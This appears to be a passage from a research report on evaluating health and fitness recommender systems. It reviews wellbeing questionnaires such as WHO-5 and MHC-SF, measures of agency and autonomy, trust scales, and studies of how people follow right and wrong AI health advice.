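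The OECD (2025) guidelines for national surveys divide people's own view of their lives into three parts. Affect is how someone feels over a short period, such as happy, worried or calm. Life evaluation is their considered judgement of how satisfied they are with life. Eudaimonia is living well, with purpose, competence, growth and autonomy. The guidelines treat health separately, and distinguish how healthy people say they are from how satisfied they are with their health. Someone with a chronic illness may report poor health and still be satisfied with how they manage it.

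These can move in different directions. Suppose a runner follows a strict plan for 12 weeks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to run 5 km | 31 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Happiness yesterday (0–10) | 7 | 5 |
| Tiredness yesterday (0–10) | 4 | 7 |
| Satisfaction with life (0–10) | 7 | 7 |
| Feeling that one's activities are worthwhile (0–10) | 6 | 8 |

The plan made this person fitter and gave them a sense of purpose, but made them less happy from day to day. Whether that is a good result depends on the person's goals. Someone training for a first marathon might accept it, while someone who took up running to improve their mood would not. Evaluators should decide which of these outcomes matters most before collecting data. Otherwise, they will be tempted to report whichever one improved.

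The OECD's shortest set of questions takes about a minute and covers life satisfaction, whether life's activities feel worthwhile, and average pain over the past seven days. The pain question would be useful for exercise recommenders, because a user with a strained calf can answer it even if they haven't linked the injury to the app. The OECD advises asking these questions early in a survey and not straight after questions about health or money, which can influence the answers. By the same reasoning, an app should not ask about life satisfaction just after showing a list of missed workouts.

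### The WHO-5 index

The WHO-5 is a five-item questionnaire about the past two weeks. People answer each statement on a scale from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). One person's answers might be:

| Statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 3 |
| I have felt calm and relaxed | 3 |
| I have felt active and vigorous | 2 |
| I woke up feeling fresh and rested | 4 |
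| My daily life has been filled with things that interest me | 3 |

The answers add up to 15, and multiplying by 4 gives a score out of 100:

$$4 \times (3+3+2+4+3) = 60.$$

According to WHO (2024), a score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and a need to check for conditions such as depression. This person is above that cut-off. *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a review of 213 articles, concluded that the questionnaire is a valid outcome measure for clinical trials.

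Two of the five statements are about energy and sleep, which matters for exercise recommenders. A runner in a heavy training month might answer 2 instead of 4 to both and lose 16 points while feeling just as cheerful, calm and interested in life as before. Exhaustion does reduce wellbeing, so the lower score is not wrong, but it does not show that the runner's mood got worse. Evaluators interested in mood should ask about it separately, because the OECD advises against using single WHO-5 answers to measure particular emotions.

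### What size of change matters

Researchers often treat a change of 10 points on the WHO-5 as clinically relevant. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, and *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial with working women, both use this threshold. An older scoring sheet from the WHO Collaborating Center for Mental Health attributes it to John Ware in 1995. WHO's 2024 edition gives no threshold for change. An individual's score must change by at least 12 points to meet the 10-point threshold, because scores move in steps of 4.

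Even 12 points may be noise. Schougaard, de Thurah and colleagues, in *Test-retest reliability and measurement error of the Danish WHO-5 Well-being Index*, analysed the answers of 554 people with epilepsy who completed the questionnaire twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average barely moved, from 70.6 to 70.4, but individual scores varied considerably. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical random error in one score, was 8.51 points. The smallest individual change that is unlikely to be random error is then

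$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 8.51 \approx 23.6.$$

The score of the person in the example would have to rise from 60 to 84 before an evaluator could be fairly sure of an improvement. This threshold may be too strict, because the researchers did not ask whether patients' mental health had changed between the two questionnaires, so some of what they counted as error may have been real change.

Random errors largely cancel out in group averages. With 200 people in each group and the spread of scores found in the Danish study, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The 10-point rule is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging whether one user has benefited. But an average gain of 3 points might mean everyone gained a little, or that a quarter of users gained 12 points and the rest gained nothing.

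Apps that react to individual scores are more exposed to noise. *The Reliable Change Index (RCI) of the WHO-5 in primary prevention* (2018) covers 1,338 people who received brief psychological help after their scores had fallen by 15 points over three months. Only 35% had a statistically reliable change, and the other 65% may have had ordinary fluctuations. A coaching app that switched to gentler workouts after every 15-point fall might therefore be reacting mostly to noise. The gentler workouts would also seem to help, because unusually low scores tend to return to a person's normal level anyway.

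### The Mental Health Continuum Short Form

The Mental Health Continuum Short Form (MHC-SF) covers more of what it means to function well. Lamers, Westerhof and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating the Psychometric Properties of the Mental Health Continuum-Short Form (MHC-SF)*, describe mental health as including positive feelings and positive functioning in one's own life and in the community, as well as the absence of illness. It has 14 items about the past month: 3 on emotional wellbeing (such as feeling happy), 5 on social wellbeing (such as belonging to a community) and 6 on psychological wellbeing (such as having a sense of direction). Answers run from 0 ("never") to 5 ("every day"), so the total is between 0 and 70.

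Researchers can also sort people into three categories. People count as "flourishing" if they give a 4 or 5 to at least one emotional item and at least six of the other eleven items. They are "languishing" if they give a 0 or 1 to at least one emotional item and at least six of the other eleven. Everyone else counts as having moderate mental health.

The total has no suggested cut-offs, and the categories are a poor guide to how much someone has changed. A person who raises all 14 answers from 2 to 3 gains 14 points but stays in the moderate category. Someone else can move from moderate to flourishing by changing a single answer from 3 to 4. A trial that reports categories should also report the total.

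Yeo and Suárez (2022), in *Validation of the mental health continuum-short form*, tested the questionnaire on 299 people in Singapore and 258 in Australia. A single general factor explained most of the variation in answers, so they consider the total score more informative than the separate scores for emotional, social and psychological wellbeing. The total may work well for describing a population, but it is less suitable for testing a recommender. A meal planner is unlikely to affect answers to "the way our society works makes sense to you", which is one of five social items that together account for 25 of the 70 points.

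A recommender that raised each of the three emotional answers by one step would add 3 points to the total. In the trial of mental-health app recommendations discussed earlier, *Efficacy of a Web-Based Guided Recommendation Service for a Curated List*, the estimated difference in the total was 0.63 points (95% interval −2.26 to 3.53), which does not rule out such a gain. The interval for the emotional items alone, −0.72 to 0.68, rules it out.

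### Repeated surveys and long follow-up

People remember their feelings most accurately over short periods, according to the OECD. Researchers can send brief questions to people's phones every evening or several times a day, a method called experience sampling, instead of asking about the past month. The OECD considers diaries the best way for population surveys to measure felt emotion. In its recommended diary, people rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). A runner might rate an interval session −1 and the evening after it +2, a difference that one question about the whole week wouldn't show. If an app also randomises its suggestions, researchers can compare moods on evenings with and without a suggestion.

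Repeating a questionnaire also reduces noise. Averaging four WHO-5 scores before a programme and four after it would halve the smallest detectable individual change, from about 24 points to 12, if the errors are independent. But each questionnaire covers two weeks, so this would take eight weeks before the programme and eight after. Shorter questions can be repeated sooner, but this can annoy people or make them think about their mood more than they otherwise would.

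Frequent surveys also need willing participants. In the four-week study of the exercise app Bloom, Jörke and colleagues made the five-question daily survey optional. They paid people more if they completed more surveys, up to $250, an incentive that ordinary app users don't have.

People who stop answering questionnaires usually differ from those who continue, so their absence can make a harmful app look helpful, as dropout from trials can. In the Danish study, only 554 of 1,640 patients completed the second questionnaire, and those who did not were younger and had rated their health lower. *Improving Well-being With a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* included only users who had completed the WHO-5 at least twice, which left out anyone who stopped after the first.

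People may also change the standard by which they judge themselves, which researchers call response shift. One Bloom participant had felt they were not doing enough exercise, but after using the app's AI coach, they realised that digging holes in the garden counted. A person like this could become more satisfied with their activity without moving any more. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because the coach itself may have changed the standard. The greater satisfaction is a benefit if the app is meant to make people feel better about their activity, but the score is misleading if it is supposed to show that they are more active.

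One partial remedy is to ask people at the end to rate their starting point again. Suppose someone rates their satisfaction with their activity as 2 out of 5 at the start and 4 at the end, but now thinks the starting point deserved a 3. Half of the apparent gain might come from a changed standard. But this method relies on memory, and people who expect a programme to help may remember their earlier life as worse than it was. The OECD has a similar question about past life satisfaction, and its 2025 update shortened the recall period from five years to one.

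### Control, autonomy and the sense of agency

Researchers use "agency" for several things that a health recommender can affect separately. One is control over settings, such as being able to change a goal, reject a workout or delete something the system has inferred. Another is autonomy, or acting for reasons one endorses. A man who dislikes running but wants to stay fit for his grandchildren can run autonomously. If he runs only to stop the app's reproachful messages, he has little autonomy, even if he can adjust every setting.

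The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the feeling of control during an action from the judgement people make afterwards. Someone who starts a suggested workout almost automatically may feel little control at the time but later judge that it was their own choice.

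Stray and colleagues use the terms differently again, with "control" meaning power over the recommender and "agency" meaning power over the rest of one's life. The difference matters for coaching because an app might let users adjust everything but leave them unable to plan a week of exercise without it.

### Scales for agency

Questionnaires for recommenders usually measure perceived control. ResQue, a widely used example, includes statements about whether users feel they can tell the system what they want and change their profile. These statements are short and easy to adapt, but they measure only what users believe about the controls.

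The Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures autonomy by asking why people do something healthy, such as exercising or eating well. The usual version lists 15 reasons, which people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). Six are autonomous, such as wanting to take responsibility for one's health. Six are controlled, such as feeling guilty otherwise or wanting others' approval. The other three describe a lack of motivation. Researchers often subtract the average for controlled reasons from the average for autonomous ones:

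| Person | Autonomous reasons | Controlled reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

User A wants to exercise but also feels considerable pressure to do so, while user B has little motivation of either kind. The difference between the two averages is the same for both users, so researchers should report both averages. The questionnaire also covers only reasons for exercising, so it doesn't show whether a user who fully endorses exercise resents the app's coach.

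Need-satisfaction scales come from self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). A common general version has 24 statements rated from 1 to 5. It measures satisfaction and frustration of each need separately, because having few choices is different from feeling coerced. Versions for technology have separate questions about the interface, the task it supports and the user's life as a whole. An evaluator could use them to detect a digital coach that is pleasant to use but makes exercise feel like an obligation.

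General scales can miss the effects of a single app. The Sense of Agency Scale measures how far people feel in control of what they do in general, which a few unwanted workout prompts may not change. Questions labelled "autonomy" can also measure different things. The MHC-SF's autonomy item is about whether people feel confident to think or express their own ideas, while the OECD's is about whether they can do what they really want and value in life. The OECD item is closer to what matters for a coaching app, though neither is specifically about such apps.

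### Recommendations and the sense of agency on YouTube

Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 YouTube users in the United States to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time there, and three that made them feel less in control. Of the 720 answers, 467 named a specific part of the app's design. Recommendations came up most often, mostly as something that reduced control.

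| Feature | Mentions | Share saying "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| – irrelevant ones | 42 | 100% |
| – relevant ones | 45 | 53% |
| – options for customising them | 41 | 81% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

Better predictions would probably reduce the complaints about irrelevant videos, but they would not help people who objected to relevant recommendations because these were hard to resist. A recommender can therefore become more precise without making users feel more in control. Playlists and subscriptions, which let people decide in advance what to see, had no negative mentions.

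The survey counted mentions but didn't measure how strongly people felt, and everyone had to give three answers of each kind. Participants had to have spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week, and their median use was 101 minutes a day. Their explanations may also be biased, since they credited their own willpower 28 times for feeling in control but blamed it only once for feeling less in control.

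The study concerns video, so its percentages do not apply to health. People who lose control on YouTube typically watch more than they planned, whereas someone who installs a running coach app often wants it to make them do something they would otherwise avoid. Feeling pushed may therefore be part of what they signed up for. The finding about planning seems more likely to apply to health, since choosing the week's workouts on Sunday resembles making a playlist.

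### Measuring agency with an AI coach

The 2026 study of Bloom shows how a questionnaire can miss the kind of agency that matters. Jörke and colleagues included no scale of autonomous motivation or need satisfaction. Their nearest measure was an adapted nine-item questionnaire on shared decision-making, in which people rated how far they chose their exercise plan together with the system. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.1 with the AI coach and fell by 0.2 without it. This is another survey difference that they did not test for statistical significance.

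This result is weak evidence about autonomy. People without the coach picked their own activities from a menu, so they had nobody to share the decision with. They may have had more control over their plans and still scored lower on a questionnaire about collaboration.

The interviews are more informative. One participant said of the coach, "It put you in control, but it was like holding your hand". Another had plenty of control over the plan but complained that the coach accepted whatever they proposed and never pushed them to do more. Giving participants the Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire before and after a longer trial would show whether people with the coach came to exercise for reasons they endorsed or to please it.

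### A user who feels free while being steered

Suppose a fitness app offers three workouts every morning and the user picks one, unaware that the company chose all three to promote its paid classes. The user likes having a choice, values exercise and feels responsible for doing it. The user would score high on perceived control, autonomous motivation and sense of agency, because none of the questionnaires covers the workouts the app left out.

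Stray and colleagues warn that controls that do nothing can satisfy users, and that users may fail to notice controls that have large effects. Evaluators should therefore combine questionnaires with checks of the system itself, such as the reachability test described earlier, which calculates how far users could change their recommendations.

An evaluator could also tell a random half of users how the app selects the workouts, then ask both halves about their autonomy. If the informed users score much lower, the earlier high scores probably depended on users not knowing this. If the scores are similar, users may not mind the steering. The test is imperfect because any mention of a commercial motive may make people suspicious even of good workouts. But it is fairer than treating all influence as a loss of agency, since a physiotherapist also chooses which exercises to offer, and most patients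 would approve of the reasons.

### A user who chooses to hand decisions over

A tired parent who asks an app to choose every dinner for a month would score low on perceived control, but they have made a choice they endorse. That choice would count as autonomous under self-determination theory, and more settings would only give the parent more work.

Lukoff and colleagues found a similar preference in design sessions with 13 YouTube users. Participants wanted more control when they had a specific purpose, such as finding a recipe, and were happy with less when they wanted to relax. One participant said of a version without recommendations, "I'm in control, but the problem is I'm spending more time".

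The two users therefore differ in ways that no single measure captures:

| Measure | Steered without knowing | Chose to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | High | Low |
| Autonomous reasons for the healthy behaviour | High | High |
| Actual influence on each suggestion | Low | Low |
| Knows and accepts how the system decides | No | Yes |

Evaluators could ask people how much control they want as well as how much they have. This would distinguish a parent who wants 2 out of 5 and has 2, and so has no complaint, from a user who wants 4 and has 1. It would not detect the steered user, who thinks they already have the control they want, so evaluators would still need to ask whether people know and accept how the system decides.

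People who delegate also need to be able to change their minds. An evaluator can test this by asking users to change a goal or reject a plan, then recording whether they succeed and whether the next suggestions change. Carl, the invented cyclist, might have been content to let his device plan every ride until he hurt his knee, but the device would have failed this test when he needed to change his goal.

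## Trust ratings and experiments on following good and bad advice

Trust questionnaires measure how much people trust a recommender system, such as an app that chooses their dinners, but a high score is desirable only if the system's advice is good. To find out whether that trust is justified, researchers have to show people both good and bad advice and record which they follow.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

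Earlier, this report followed Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) in distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Their definition of trust also requires the person to be vulnerable, and they hold that trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues, 2023) takes three components of it from research on organisations: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to a set of principles). The fitness app in the earlier example, which offered only workouts that promoted its paid classes, might be high in ability but low in benevolence. Its users would probably trust it anyway, because they could not see how it chose the workouts.

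"Reliance" can mean following a system's advice or just letting the system recommend decisions. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in the second sense and calls following the recommendations "compliance". Someone who opens a training plan every morning and then does something else relies on the plan in this sense but does not comply with it. The experiments below mostly concern whether people follow advice, so "reliance" here means following it.

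### Trust questionnaires

The most cited scale comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). It has 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, so researchers usually reverse those answers and average all 12.

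Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, list several weaknesses of this scale. People's answers tend to be too positive, and later analyses found that the scale measures trust and distrust separately rather than as a single quality. Its wording is also very general. Someone who has just read advice about a rash has little basis for judging whether a system "behaves in an underhanded manner". Kopka and colleagues add that most trust scales measure how trustworthy a system seems, which is different from a person's willingness to act on its advice.

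Questionnaires for recommenders have only a few items on trust. ResQue (Pu, Chen and Hu, 2011) includes "The recommender can be trusted" and a statement about being confident of liking the recommended items, both rated from 1 to 5. The second statement works for films but is less useful for food, because someone can be confident of liking a dessert that is bad for their blood sugar. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) measures trust in technology as a personal trait, for example by asking whether technology's usefulness is overrated. This helps explain why two people react differently to the same recommender, but it doesn't evaluate the recommender itself.

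The TAIGHA scale asks about one piece of health advice. Kopka and colleagues had a language model write 60 statements, discarded most of them with an automated procedure, and kept the 10 that passed a review by ten experts. The short version has four, and one person's answers, from 1 to 5, might be:

| Statement | Subscale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice | Trust | 4 |
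| I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions | Trust | 5 |
| I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks | Distrust | 2 |
| I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account | Distrust | 3 |

Averaging each pair gives 4.5 for trust and 2.5 for distrust. Keeping the two scores separate is useful because a change to an app may affect only one. For instance, citing a source might make people less tense about the advice without making them feel more positive about it.

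To validate the scale, the team gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days, or look after themselves. The participants then read advice from an AI model and chose again. Only 146 had first chosen something different from what the AI recommended, so only they could show reliance by switching. Counting the other participants' agreement as reliance would have credited the AI with decisions they had already made.

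Among the 146, the correlation between trust scores on Kopka and colleagues' scale and switching was 0.35 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.49), so the scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched. The correlation was 0.24 for the scale by Jian and colleagues and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust technology. Kopka and colleagues present the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 as an advantage of their scale, but it could be due to chance. A standard test for comparing two correlations in the same people gives a p-value of roughly 0.09, if the two scales were as closely related in this group as in the whole sample.

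The validation also judges a trust scale by whether it predicts switching, regardless of whether the advice was right, so a scale that passes predicts following both good and bad advice. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour alongside trust whenever possible.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use conversational agents to search for information, gives essentially these definitions. Suppose an app makes 100 suggestions, 80 right for the user and 20 wrong. Ana follows all of them. Ben follows 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Cal cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones and follows 80 at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong.

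| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Under-reliance (right ones rejected) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Over-reliance (wrong ones followed) | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Good decisions | 80 | 88 | 68 |

A good decision here means following a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Ben makes the most good decisions, but a trust questionnaire could rank Ana higher. She has never doubted the app and might answer 5 to every positive statement, while Ben has caught 16 of its mistakes and might answer 3 or 4. Click-through rate would also rank Ana higher.

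How much better off Ben is depends on the harm that wrong advice does. If following a right suggestion has a benefit of 1 and following a wrong one costs $h$, then

$$\text{Ana} = 80 - 20h, \qquad \text{Ben} = 72 - 4h, \qquad \text{Cal} = 64 - 16h.$$

Ben does better than Ana whenever $h$ is above 0.5. At $h = 3$, where a wrong suggestion does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Ben's total is 60 and Ana's is 20. Above $h = 4$, Ana would be better off not using the app.

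Cal follows 80% of suggestions from an app that is right 80% of the time, so his overall level of trust seems to match its quality. Lee and See would describe this as good calibration but poor resolution, their term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Evaluators need both error rates, because comparing only average trust with average accuracy would give Cal a perfect mark even though he makes fewer good decisions than Ana.

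Calculating them requires someone to decide which suggestions were right. This is difficult for advice about the body, because neither an injury like Maria's nor a safe session proves whether a workout was good advice. Researchers avoid some of this difficulty by using invented cases with answers agreed in advance.

### Whether people can tell good health advice from bad

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Each read 15 short chatbot answers, two accurate and one inaccurate for each of five health problems, then rated from 1 to 7 whether the advice was accurate and whether they would follow it. The table averages the ratings for the two accurate answers to each problem.

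| Problem | Thought the accurate advice was accurate | Thought the inaccurate advice was accurate | Would follow accurate advice (1–7) | Would follow inaccurate advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Rash | 76% | 22% | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Child with a high fever | 68% | 17% | 4.6 | 2.5 |

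On average, people accepted 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones, so they did much better than guessing. Age, previous use of chatbots and confidence in understanding health information were not significantly associated with trust.

The inaccurate heartburn advice fooled the fewest people, and the inaccurate advice on chest pain fooled more than twice as many. This doesn't support Denecke and Gabarron's suggestion that false reassurance is easier to spot for alarming problems such as chest pain than for ambiguous ones such as heartburn. The wording is a better explanation. The heartburn answer told people to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", which sounds reckless. The headache answer attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which sounds like something a sensible friend might say.

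How often people detect bad advice therefore depends on how the researchers write it, and a study with more obvious errors would make its participants look more discerning. The survey is also limited because the two researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and nobody had to act on the advice.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) reports a less encouraging result. In this experiment, 300 people without medical training rated answers from doctors and an AI model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, with slightly but not significantly higher average ratings.

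The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The second mainly compares AI with doctors, and a doctor's hurried reply can be correct but read worse than a fluent, mistaken one. The high-accuracy AI answers beat the doctors' on most ratings and the low-accuracy ones did not, so participants may have noticed some difference in quality. Still, these ratings suggest that many people would not know whether to follow a well-written wrong answer or a plainly written correct one.

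Training helps only partly. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. In cases with a fairly clear answer, the workers followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. The study scores calibrated trust by subtracting the second figure from the first, which here would give 26 points. By the same calculation, Ben would score 70 and both Ana and Cal would score 0.

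One version of the chatbot, Health-Dept-Bot, did far better. The workers followed 90.5% of its correct answers but only 9.1% of its incorrect ones, for a score of 81.4. The percentages and the published interval suggest that the 9.1% comes from 11 incorrect answers, of which the workers followed one. If so, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 40%. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* attributes the better result to this version's interface slowing the workers down. A larger trial could test this by adding a pause to the other versions.

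People also reject good advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India compared transcripts from two chatbots. Some found one of them, Verity, "too passive" because it told the patient to rest. They expected a consultation to end in a treatment and saw a prescription as proof that care had begun. Users may object in the same way to an exercise coach that recommends a day off. They would then report low trust in one of its most useful suggestions, and a designer trying to raise the trust score might remove the rest days.

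People can also fail to benefit from good advice without rejecting it. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), an Oxford study in *Nature Medicine* found that chatbots identified the condition in nearly 95% of clinical cases when tested alone, but members of the public using them reached the right answer less than 35% of the time. Under-reliance could explain some of that gap, but people may also have left out a symptom or misunderstood the reply. A trust questionnaire would not distinguish between these causes.

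### Learning when to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments, on topics other than health, that tested whether people learn which advice to follow over repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance to the adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

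People can seldom tell whether health advice was right, because its effects are often slow to appear and changes in health may have other causes. Even the simulated construction workers described earlier, whose trust changed every hour with their health, drew the wrong conclusion from breaks that had worked. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, adds that people without medical training have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation.

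Users can check some health predictions within hours, though, such as a sleep coach's prediction of a restless night or a diet app's prediction that blood sugar will rise after a meal. Designers could use such predictions to help people judge the system, provided that it is about equally good at the things users can't check. A coach that predicts sleep very well may still give poor advice about knee pain.

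An experiment outside health shows that trust can predict reliance on advice without improving accuracy. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions, saw advice they believed came from a language model, and could then change their answers. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

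| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before the advice | 62.7% |
| Advice that conflicted with the first answer | 38.6% of trials |
| Answers reversed after conflicting advice | 58.3% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 63.1% |

People therefore changed about 22% of all their answers but became almost no more accurate, because they replaced right answers with wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse. Those who reported more trust in the model during the task took its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.58. This link is stronger than the one Kopka and colleagues found, perhaps because participants rated their trust after many decisions instead of one. The trust questions predicted behaviour very well, yet the people with the highest scores had no good reason to rely on the advice.

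### What explanations do

Said's 2025 paper recommends that systems give reasons for their suggestions. Such reasons can make mistakes more convincing, though many designers hope they will help users spot them. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse on the items that ChatGPT got wrong. In another experiment, by Kim and colleagues, people with access to AI checked facts less often when answering medical questions and performed worse. In a third, people still relied too little on the model even when it gave explanations.

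An invented example shows why researchers should report right and wrong advice separately. Suppose that adding explanations to the earlier app raises the share of right suggestions people follow from 70% to 85%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 65%:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 8 | 13 |
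| Good decisions (of 100) | 68 | 75 |
| Net benefit if a wrong one costs 3 | 32 | 29 |

Trust, uptake and the number of good decisions all increase, but users end up slightly worse off. If each wrong suggestion carried a penalty of 2, the explanations would be worth having. An average over all suggestions would not show this.

Hulstijn and colleagues propose metrics for explainable recommenders in food and health, using a system that suggests recipes, explains them and lets users respond. They argue for combining objective measures, such as the length of a conversation and the number of misunderstandings, with subjective ones, such as satisfaction and trust. If dissatisfied users had longer conversations, for example, developers can search the logs for the misunderstanding that caused the delay.

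To judge an explanation, they adapt a model by Hoffman and colleagues with four kinds of test. For a recipe recommender, these might be:

| Test | Possible use with a recipe recommender |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Developers check in the logs that a user who asked "why this recipe?" got an answer to that question |
| Satisfaction | Users rate the explanation |
| Comprehension | Users say which ingredient the system would have to change to suit a low-salt diet |
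| Performance | Users choose a suitable meal |

The comprehension test is the most valuable addition, because a user can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. Hulstijn and colleagues also insist on measuring trust separately from transparency, since a system can be transparent and still give its users good reason not to trust it. But they judge a system's overall success by user satisfaction, which is a poor rule for health advice because users can be satisfied with bad advice.

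An evaluator could make the performance test stricter by including a few recipes that break the system's own stated rule, such as a salty soup with an explanation about lowering blood pressure. Good explanations should make users more likely to reject the soup. If users become more likely to accept it, the explanations are only persuasive. Running this test in a real app would mean deliberately giving people bad advice, so it belongs in a laboratory study where participants don't eat the recommended food.

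### What stated uncertainty does

Hedged wording seems to have little effect by itself. People rated Denecke and Gabarron's confident and tentative chatbot answers as almost equally confident, with averages of 5.4 and 5.3 for accurate advice and 4.0 and 4.1 for inaccurate advice. Participants apparently judged how confident an answer sounded largely by whether they believed it. Said and Weilenmann's proposal to vary how directly a coach speaks would therefore need a check that users notice the difference.

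Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share who would do so ranged from 50% for accurate advice on a rash to 89% for the reckless advice on heartburn, so the advice itself seems to have mattered more. The survey could not isolate the effect of disclaimers because six of the seven answers with one were accurate, compared with four of the eight without.

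Numbers may communicate uncertainty better. Chen and colleagues built a tool that recommended working hours to gig drivers, who deliver food or carry passengers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. It estimated earnings for each hour of the week and chose the most profitable hours that fitted the driver's availability. The researchers followed 51 drivers over repeated use and compared four ways of presenting the estimates:

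| Version | What drivers saw |
|---|---|
| Reference | Average expected earnings for the week and for each hour |
| Daily | Average expected earnings for each day and each hour |
| Range | Average, pessimistic and optimistic earnings for the week and each hour |
| Range with hedging | The same range, described as what "a driver following this schedule" earns on average |

The pessimistic and optimistic figures came from the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. Ranges increased trust, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that they would reduce it by drawing attention to the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that a driver who earns $520 would consider an estimate of exactly $600 wrong but a range of $480 to $720 correct. Trust and willingness to rely on the tool also depended on how accurate drivers thought its estimates were.

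Daily estimates and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. This is good evidence that people's reliance on a tool can differ from their trust in it, and that an evaluator who measured only one would misjudge a design. It doesn't show whether the extra reliance helped the drivers. If their low trust was justified, relying on the tool more made things worse. The size of each effect is also uncertain, because the study tested four versions with 51 people.

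A health app could copy the format by telling a user that people who follow its sleep plan usually gain 10 to 50 minutes a night. But drivers can check the range against their earnings every week, and a bad schedule mainly loses them money. The app would also have to report possible harm along with the range of benefits. For example, a running plan that predicts a 2 to 5 minute improvement over 10 kilometres would also need to include the chance of a strained calf.

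### The Apple Health AI Usage Study

The experiments so far had between 51 and a few hundred participants, and most used invented cases. On 15 November 2026, Apple launched a study of health AI in everyday life that up to 200,000 people in the United States can join. Participants must be at least 21 and own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model. They ask health questions in an app. It answers using technology from OpenEvidence, whose AI platform is popular with doctors, and links each answer to published research. The study lasts a year, according to AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026).

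With its AI health study, Apple wants to learn what drives trust, how good and understandable the answers are, and what people do about their health in everyday life. Participants can share data such as resting heart rate, sleep, activity and lab results, so someone who asks how to lower their resting heart rate may get advice based on their own measurements. They rate answers on criteria that include accuracy and relevance, according to Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026), and complete surveys. The app answers questions but doesn't send unprompted suggestions, so it is more a chatbot than a coach, though much of its advice could still affect what people eat or how they exercise.

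Participants' accuracy ratings will show what people believe about the answers but can't establish which answers are correct, since Denecke and Gabarron's participants accepted almost a quarter of the inaccurate advice. Measuring over-reliance would require clinicians to check the answers independently and the researchers to find out what people did next. Inquisitr reports that OpenEvidence deletes questions and answers within 24 hours, so any later check would depend on what Apple keeps.

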